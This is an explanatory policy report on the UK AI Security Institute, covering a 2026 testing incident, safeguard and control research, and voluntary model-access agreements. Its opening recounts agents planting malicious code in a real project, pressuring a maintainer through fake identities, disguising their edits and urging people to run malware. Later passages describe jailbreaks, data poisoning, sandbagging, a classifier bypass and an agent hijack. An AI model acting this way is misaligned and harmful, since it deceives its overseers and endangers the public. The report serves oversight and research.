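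Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and created false identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind.

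The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It admitted that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases. The agents used the internet connection that the testers had given them, and none broke out of the sandbox or attacked the institute's systems.

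The agents misbehaved while trying to complete the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led them to believe they could not complete it within the rules, but they also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models already trained to behave well needed that instruction. The institute could not say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

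AISI had some warning. Four days before the first of these actions, it published a study of cheating in which a model faced an impossible task and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. That attempt also set off an alert. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during safety testing that same month. AISI conceded that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer.

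AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. With support from the NCSC, it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Some of these changes may make the tests less realistic, since a real attacker can use the whole internet, and AISI will have to allow for that when a model fails.

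AISI also began to study the behaviour deliberately. In late September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This suggests that the problem was not limited to Mythos 5 or to one badly configured test.

Responsibility for the incident is hard to assign because AISI chose the open connection and wrote the faulty prompt, while Anthropic and OpenAI trained the models that misbehaved. AISI deserves credit for publishing the numbers and its own mistakes, and for telling the affected parties, including GitHub, the site where much of the incident took place. But it investigated itself, set the conditions for resuming its tests and announced that it had met them. It planned an independent review by METR, but the two organisations were still discussing the scope in August.

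A minister answers to Parliament for the institute's work, but the government had moved the institute to the Cabinet Office only days before the incident, so ministers there had had little time to learn about that work. The Health and Safety Executive, an outside inspector, can order British laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens to stop. Tests of dangerous AI models apparently have no equivalent inspector, although this test reached members of the public who had never agreed to take part.

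## Research beyond testing: safeguards, best practice and joint work

Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but it does not make the model safer. Many of the British institute's publications are not about a particular model release. Its staff study how to prevent misuse and keep AI systems under human control. The institute also funds outside researchers, tracks how fast AI is advancing, and tries to turn its findings into practices that developers share.

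### Safeguards and alignment

In March 2025 the AI Security Institute described several ways to protect a model that runs on its developer's computers. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use in real time, reserve less restricted versions for vetted users, and keep these defences working after release.

Most of these safeguards fail once the weights are public, because a user can run the model without the monitor and train the refusals away. Researchers have therefore looked for protections inside the model. In one method, pretraining data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material before training so the model never learns from it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported tests of this method on open-weight protein models, which are specialised biology tools. The filtering was effective and selective, but it did not necessarily survive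 fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Someone with suitable data and some skill could therefore teach the model what the developer had left out, though the method is still useful against people who have neither.

The institute also attacks safeguards to find their weaknesses. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's defences, and a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests. In February 2026 the institute's red team, the staff who simulate attacks, published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such work can help attackers as well as developers. The software industry has long handled this problem by telling a product's maker about a flaw before telling the public. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre have studied how far that practice can work for AI safeguards.

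Attackers can also interfere with a model before anyone uses it by planting harmful documents where a developer is likely to collect training data. Joint work by the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025 suggested that this kind of poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. About 250 documents were enough to create a simple backdoor in every model they tested, although the largest had more than twenty times as many parameters as the smallest.

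Alignment research is the study of how to build AI that does what people intend. A related field, control, covers ways to limit the damage if alignment fails, such as using a second system to monitor the first for sabotage. In July 2026 the institute's control team published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally. That October it examined why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during the institute's tests. *Ask Don't Tell*, a more modest piece of alignment work, found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is.

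### Grants

The table gives the size of the three main grant programmes the institute has run. Figures for two of them come from AISI's *Grants* page. The Challenge Fund total comes from Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and the Systemic Safety Grants total comes from the funding directory Granted AI.

| Programme | Total money | Projects | Size of each grant |
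|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants (2024) | £8.5 million, of which £4 million at first | 20 in the first phase | Up to £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund (2025) | £5 million | 25 to 100 if fully spent | £50,000–£200,000 |
| Alignment Project (2025) | £27 million | 60 | £50,000–£1 million |

The Systemic Safety Grants support research on what happens when hospitals, financial markets and energy grids come to rely on AI. The Challenge Fund pays for work on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI, and researchers outside Britain can apply.

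The Alignment Project is the largest and most selective. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, about one in thirteen of the original applications. The average grant is about £450,000. A coalition of governments, charities and companies provides the money, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. Anthropic and Microsoft also contribute, so developers whose models the institute tests help pay for its research programme.

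The institute announced the awards in February 2026, and most of them fund speculative, long-term projects. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives to study what an AI system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Training can reach many possible solutions, and with current optimisers it is hard to predict which one. The Stanford method should reach them according to a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer results.

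None of this work would fit easily into a testing team, which is a good reason to pay outsiders to do it. In February the institute promised to open the next funding round that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* page now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who want a career in alignment need more predictable funding.

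### Reports on trends

In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which combined two years of test results. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. The institute also found that models still struggled with realistic cyber challenges that require success at several stages, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. That finding was out of date about four months later, when Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a practice network.

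Such reports are an example of reflective analysis, which studies risks without acting on a particular model or company. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute also uses its findings in its daily work with developers, security agencies and other countries. A yearly report goes out of date quickly, and the institute now publishes shorter analyses between reports.

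One of these, from July 2026, is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It measures how long hacking abilities take to spread from closed models to open-weight ones. The method is simple. Testers give open and closed models the same tasks, find a closed model that performed about as well as the open one, and compare release dates:

gap = release date of the open model − release date of the matching closed model.

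The main comparison used 70 short tasks. The institute estimates that 18 of them need only a general technical background, 25 need one to three years of experience in cybersecurity, 19 need three to ten, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institute has 96 such tasks but used 70 to compare the results with older ones. When it repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, the open models matched the same closed models as before.

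The researchers also used The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. They ran each model ten times and averaged the number of steps it completed.

| Open model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
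| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline gap of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model. The gap for open models released between January and September 2025 was six to ten months. The institute considers the network results weaker evidence, because it has far fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to plan over a long period. It also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

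Open models can fall further behind closed models in ability even as the gap in months shrinks. Suppose the length of task that the best closed models can complete doubles every eight months, and open models are eight months behind. Closed models can then handle tasks twice as long as open models can. If the doubling time falls to four months and the gap to six, closed models can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long.

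Policymakers can use the gap mainly to estimate a deadline. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. Adding four to seven months, an official would have expected open models to match them between August and November. The official could have used that estimate to decide how soon hospitals and power companies had to fix old systems, and whether to ask developers to give defenders early access to the closed models. The institute warned, however, that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those advances, so a careful official would have prepared for August without assuming that open models would catch up by then.

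The study also found that, at list prices, a 100-million-token run on a practice network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's, which matters for any attack where failing has few consequences for the attacker.

The gap alone isn't enough for a government to decide whether to restrict open models, because they also have benefits. A hospital can use them while keeping its data on its own machines, for example, and the institute needs access to weights for some of its safety research. But the figure makes the trade-off more concrete for developers and officials. Z.ai later delayed the release of the weights for its next model, GLM-5.3, because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. There is no evidence that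 the British study influenced this decision.

### From guidance to law

Research findings change companies' behaviour only if people turn them into norms, which usually happens in stages. An official body first publishes voluntary guidance. If developers adopt it and find that it works, it becomes best practice. A standards organisation can then write a formal standard that is precise enough for an auditor to check compliance. The standard becomes binding when a law or contract refers to it.

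Not every norm goes through each stage. UK ministers used the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) to encourage developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Anthropic had already published one that September, so the government was partly spreading a practice that a company had started. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty had not. In 2024, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company commits to stronger protections.

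By then legislators had taken up the idea. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A practice that enough companies adopt can therefore acquire some legal weight in California without further legislation. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

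The safety policies went from guidance to law in about two years without a formal standard in between. Formal standards have lagged because most of those on AI risk management predate frontier models and cover narrow-purpose systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that rapid change has left little stable scientific consensus to write down, and that new safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management.

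On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute set out the technical practices and controls it considered most urgent. It intends to develop them with companies and with technical authorities such as the American centre, CAISSI. It wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

This puts the October statement at the guidance stage, and the institute can't move it further alone. Developers would have to adopt the practices, a standards organisation would have to agree on a text, and Parliament or a government buyer would have to refer to it. Saying that the practices are not compulsory probably helps at this point, because engineers will discuss an unfinished method more openly if they don't expect it to appear in a law the next year. But companies agree most readily to what they already do, so if the institute needs their consent at every step, the practices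 that take the most time or money may never get past the guidance stage.

Companies sometimes go further than the institute asks. Since August 2024 the institute has worked on safety cases, or structured safety arguments, and it has published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", which was stronger language than the institute used two weeks later. However, OpenAI called full safety cases a goal to work towards. It may not have taken the idea from the institute, since the aviation and nuclear industries have long used safety cases.

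The American approach is also voluntary, but more specific. In October 2026 CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) groups them into five stages:

- prepare, with technical controls and trained staff
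- detect, by monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work
- respond, by keeping evidence and shutting the activity down
- recover, by strengthening containment before restarting the agents
- report to the people affected, the government and the public

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The British institute's accident of July 2026 would fit this definition. The limit the agents broke was implicit, since nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. Notifying the government is one of the ten practices, but companies are not required to follow it.

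CAISI's guidance has a better chance of becoming binding than the British institute's, because CAISI is part of NIST, whose voluntary documents have often become requirements. Defense Department contracts, for example, require companies to follow NIST's guidelines for protecting sensitive government information on their computers. The ten practices also build on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework, so companies and government buyers already know many of the terms. The British institute has no standards organisation of its own and would have to persuade one to adopt its work.

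A contract is only one way to give a standard force. RAND, an American research organisation, has described four models for AI security:

- government enforcement against high-risk developers
- authorisation for companies that want to supply the federal government
- certification by an industry consortium
- self-regulation, with the government sharing intelligence and expertise

Britain currently comes closest to self-regulation.

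Legislators can also move too soon. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, criticised a proposed federal framework for relying on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. The framework would also have displaced state AI laws, and the think tank warned that this could happen years before the federal system could work.

### The international network

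Developers release the same model in many countries, so governments gain from testing it in similar ways. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. By the end of that year they had examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability, according to the AI Security Institute.

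A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. By February 2026 it had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the UK and US institutes had done. The new name describes the work accurately, and a government that dislikes talk of AI safety may find it easier to stay in a network focused on measurement.

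Members have also run joint testing exercises. One on AI agents, which the British institute reported in July 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. It aimed to improve testing methods rather than to rank models. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they give it different tools or stop it at different points.

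In July 2026 the members met in Seoul alongside a major machine learning conference. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents and completed the network's first best-practice document. The document took about 20 months, which is fast for ten governments but long enough for open models to catch up with at least two generations of closed ones.

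Smaller bodies contribute money, researchers and local knowledge. Canada's AI Safety Institute helps to fund the Alignment Project, and its research programme is paying for four Canadian researchers to take part. They include Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, both fellows at Amii, an Alberta research institute (Amii, 2026). The Australian institute joined the project's funders in February 2026 and agreed in May to share research findings with Britain. Bodies in Kenya, Japan or South Korea can also check whether a model's refusals work in languages that few British testers speak, since a safeguard that works in English may not work in Swahili.

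New bodies don't need to build everything themselves. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released an Engineering Playbook, which documents the software behind its tests and links to the code where it is public. An organisation can use one component or copy the whole design. With the playbook and Inspect, the institute's testing software, a team of ten could examine any open-weight model in some depth. The team would still need the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release.

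### Should the institute support private testers?

The institute also shares its tools with private organisations. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that it support a British market for AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for their makers and users. They want the institute to develop Inspect into the industry's standard tool, help companies become trusted testers, and help set the requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which already assesses testing laboratories, could then certify the firms that meet those requirements.

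They cite a government estimate that the British industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, compared with just over £1 billion now. That growth seems optimistic, but more testers are needed. Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders have no reliable way to check leading developers' safety claims. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from a parliamentary inquiry by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of those claims among ten gaps in British policy. If private firms did more of the routine checking, the institute's staff could spend more time on tests that depend on secret knowledge.

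Private testing is only useful if the testers are free to report bad results. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on testers who work inside AI companies. They asked that no frontier developer own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. British certification could include the same conditions. Certifying the quality of the tests would be much harder, since the methods are still changing and a certificate might give buyers more confidence than the science supports.

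The obvious objection to the institute supporting the market is that it already has too much to do. After the July incident, several AISI teams had to work on making its tests more secure. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, the expert Wallich warns that safety teams in public bodies do not grow as fast as private AI research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the institute could be overstretched, and that supporting the market would go beyond its present remit and need a deliberate political decision. They suggest that doing fewer tests before release would free some capacity, but those tests are the work private firms are least able to take over.

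The parts of the proposal would require very different amounts of work. The institute maintains Inspect for its own use, so supporting more outside users would add only moderately to its work. Writing requirements for critical infrastructure would take senior staff time, but mostly at the start. Helping individual companies become trusted suppliers has no natural limit, and the institute would be promoting an industry whose work it would also have to judge. Ministers kept those roles apart in 2023 by leaving the promotion of British AI to other officials. They could do so again by giving the business support to another department and asking the institute only for tools and technical requirements.

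## Access to models without legal power

A government cannot test a closed model before release unless the developer gives it access. In Britain and the United States, developers have mostly done so under voluntary agreements, and they may withdraw that access. How much testers can establish depends on the level of access, which can range from an ordinary account to the model's weights.

### Kinds of access

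Testers often have several of these kinds of access at once.

| Kind of access | Claims it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What an ordinary user can get the product to do | A refusal may hide an ability |
| Early version | What the model can do, in time to change it before release | The developer may alter the model afterwards |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do for someone who gets past its defences | Does not show how hard it is to get past them |
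| View of the written reasoning | Whether the model considered cheating or suspected a test | The model may leave things out |
| Weights | What someone could make the model do with further training | Needs a lot of computing and skill |
| Internal documents | How the safeguards work, and what the company already knows | Testers depend on the company's honesty |

The version of a model without safeguards matters most for testing its abilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both governments models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. They could also see the scores from Anthropic's classifiers, the separate programs that screen for dangerous content, and could use them to tell when a failed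 attack had come close.

OpenAI gave the British institute similar help in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It shared prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The company pointed out that real attackers have none of these advantages. A flaw that testers find with deep access is real, but an outsider might take much longer to find it. By the end of that work, defeating all of OpenAI's biological safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so the company would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

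Access to a model's written reasoning helps testers detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) notes that some cases might be visible only in that reasoning. But the British institute's study of cheating found that models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, so suspicious reasoning is stronger evidence of sandbagging than unsuspicious reasoning is of its absence.

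Developers rarely give outsiders the weights of a closed model, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. Even when a developer plans to publish the weights, outsiders may lack the means to use them fully. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work, because few organisations outside the major labs had the necessary infrastructure. The assessors therefore had to rely on the company's data.

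An assessment can also rest mostly on information from the company. METR (2026) examined how well Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and what was known about earlier models. METR also ran a few tests during ten working days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. Ten days would have been too short to gather all this information independently, but METR could not verify most of what Anthropic told it.

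### What the agreements contain

The American institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. These were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, and they gave the institute access to major new models before and after release (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Britain's institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, according to FedScoop.

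On 5 May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's new instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased. NIST described several features of the arrangements:

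- Developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards.
- Specialists from other agencies may take part in the evaluations.
- CAISI may test models in classified environments.
- The agreements also cover research and tests after release.

Britain's agreements are voluntary too. By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to a ministerial answer to Parliament. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters on 3 August 2026 that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had anything comparable.

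The British government has also signed broader memoranda with developers, beginning with Anthropic in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal was not exclusive and that ministers wanted similar agreements with other companies. OpenAI signed one that July and Google DeepMind another in December. These memoranda are public, but they mostly cover the use of AI in public services and the economy. The government has not published the detailed terms on which the institute tests models.

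Neither government has said publicly how many days testers must get, which versions developers must supply, or how much notice developers must give before ending access. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Narayan declined in a written answer to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. The American government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

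OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with private testers, which give some idea of what a developer may ask for. Testers must get the company's written approval before they publish, and whatever they learn from an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. A government may have negotiated better terms, but Parliament and the public cannot check. Some secrecy is reasonable because a published account of an unfixed flaw could help attackers, but that does not explain why the length of a testing period should be secret.

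### Why a company agrees, and when it might stop

The most obvious benefit to a company is free expert help. In July 2025, CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. At first the flaws looked harmless because of the product's other defences. The testers then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

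The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses that year. Government testers found that they could get a request past an early Anthropic classifier by adding a false note that a human had reviewed it. Another attack led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. The companies chose which examples to publish, so these probably show the collaboration at its best. Even so, this kind of work is valuable, and companies pay security firms a lot of money for it.

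Testing also helps a company's reputation, because the company can tell customers and politicians that a government has examined its model. Companies may also hope that testing will lead to lighter or simpler rules. When OpenAI signed its American agreement in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", SC Magazine reported. California's legislature had just passed a state bill on frontier models, which OpenAI opposed. The company has since proposed that the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems, as part of "a single national frontier safety regime". The May 2026 agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The timing may be a coincidence,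 but a company that expects compulsory testing has good reason to show that voluntary testing works.

The main drawback for a company is delay, which is small if a government tests the model while the company finishes its own checks, and larger if the company has to wait. Leaks are another risk, because testers learn about unreleased products and weaknesses in those products' defences. A company might also fear an embarrassing report, although its right to approve the report could reduce that risk.

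A company that waits two weeks for tests may lose customers to a rival that does not, but if every leading company waits, none of them loses its place. Each may therefore take part only while it expects the others to do so, and cooperation that has lasted for years could end quickly once one company drops out. Ministers may see no warning in the test results, because companies could leave while still thinking well of the testers.

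All of these reasons concern the company and its competitors. In autumn 2026 the pressure came instead from the companies' own government.

### September and October 2026

The American government had already shown that it could cut off foreign users. In June 2026 it imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A speaker in a House of Lords exchange on 16 June said President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Altman agreed but told staff this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the government was in practice deciding which companies got new models first.

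The British institute kept its access through the summer, and tested Mythos 5 in July. That changed with the next version.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, without British testing |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which the British institute has tested |
| 9 September | British media carry a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 |
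| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until a US review |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The *Telegraph* reports that the White House has reversed its request |

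Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between reports of the request and reports of its reversal. The institute probably lacked access to Anthropic's newest model for longer, since 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the news of the reversal.

#### The reasons each side gave

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. "This has been our policy with every new frontier model," the official said (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The reason is plausible, since a model that is very good at finding software flaws may find them in government networks. It also fits the 30-day early-access period in Executive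 Order 14409. But the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so either the policy had exceptions or American testers had finished early enough to leave the British some time.

Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving the institute out. It announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). This restriction does not fully explain the decision, because the UK had tested Mythos 5 even though that model was also limited to selected US organisations (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

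Pressure from the White House is the likeliest reason Anthropic withheld the model from British researchers, although the reported request came to light more than three weeks after the release. Another possible reason is the July incident, in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during a British test. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards, but caution about cyber tests would not have required it to withhold the model from British researchers studying other risks. The company also does not appear to have been punishing the institute for its critical report, since in October it published its own study of the incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent one.

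The British government avoided criticising anyone. The Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic" and had just tested GPT-6 Astra. The *Financial Times* reported that officials privately feared American developers were becoming protectionist, according to The Next Web's summary, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

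#### What went untested

Mythos 5.1 did receive some outside testing. METR assessed its research abilities, and Anthropic reportedly gave comparable American organisations access. The British institute could also use Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model, which blocks some sensitive work. But it could not test Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version, before release, when its findings might still have influenced the safeguards.

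In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company cautioned that these figures did not predict behaviour in real use. The institute had uncovered the harmful behaviour and had the most relevant experience for checking the figures, but it had no chance to do so before the release.

The three models released on 22 September also appear to have missed British testing. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get them and that this was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Neither company had confirmed the report. Once a model is on general sale, the institute can buy access like anyone else, but by then the model's safeguards are on and the public is already using it.

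The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had limited access. It began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of negotiation, but it did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

#### The reversal

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarised the *Telegraph*'s account, which credited the reversal to Narayan's private lobbying. The reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither government published any terms, so it is unclear whether American testers must still go first or how long they may take. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that representatives for Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions.

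The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November, so its access to OpenAI's models had resumed. The companies apparently still had commercial reasons to give the institute access, but these had not been strong enough to make either company publicly resist a White House request. An American company values the goodwill of a British testing body much less than that of the government that controls its exports.

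### Should access be a legal right?

Critics took the episode as evidence that Britain needs a law. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". Voluntary testing can also miss the companies that most need it, since a careless developer has more reason to refuse a test than a careful one. A legal duty to allow testing would apply to both, and no company could gain time by refusing.

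MPs had raised the question before the White House request became public. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Three days later, speakers at an event in Parliament called for licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for the institute (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*).

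Solving some of the problems cited in support of a law would take more than a right of access. In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. Compulsory access would help testers find such a problem, but someone would still need the power or the will to make the company fix it.

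Narayan has defended the voluntary system by pointing to its results, and said in August that he would consider regulation if it no longer protected the public well enough. His claim of access to almost every Western frontier model was a good argument at the time, but four weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving that access.

The stronger argument for keeping access voluntary is that companies may cooperate more fully when the law does not force them to. In 2025 OpenAI's engineers met the British testers roughly once a week and built special configurations for them, and Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases. A law that requires a company to hand over a model by a certain date can hardly make its engineers helpful. A company compelled by law might send every question through its lawyers and supply only what the law specified. It would also have less reason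 to mention weaknesses that testers had not asked about.

Legislators would also have to decide what counts as the model. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether a testing duty would cover only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. A narrow definition could miss the most dangerous version, while a broad one could require a new test whenever a company added a tool. Regulators could update a definition more easily than Parliament can amend an Act, but they would still struggle to keep up with companies that release several models in a month.

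#### American companies and British law

A British law would be most effective against companies that sell models in Britain. Parliament could make early access a condition of sale, much as the EU has given its AI Office a legal right to access general-purpose models. The condition would be weaker than the EU's because Britain's market is smaller, and a company might delay a British release instead of complying.

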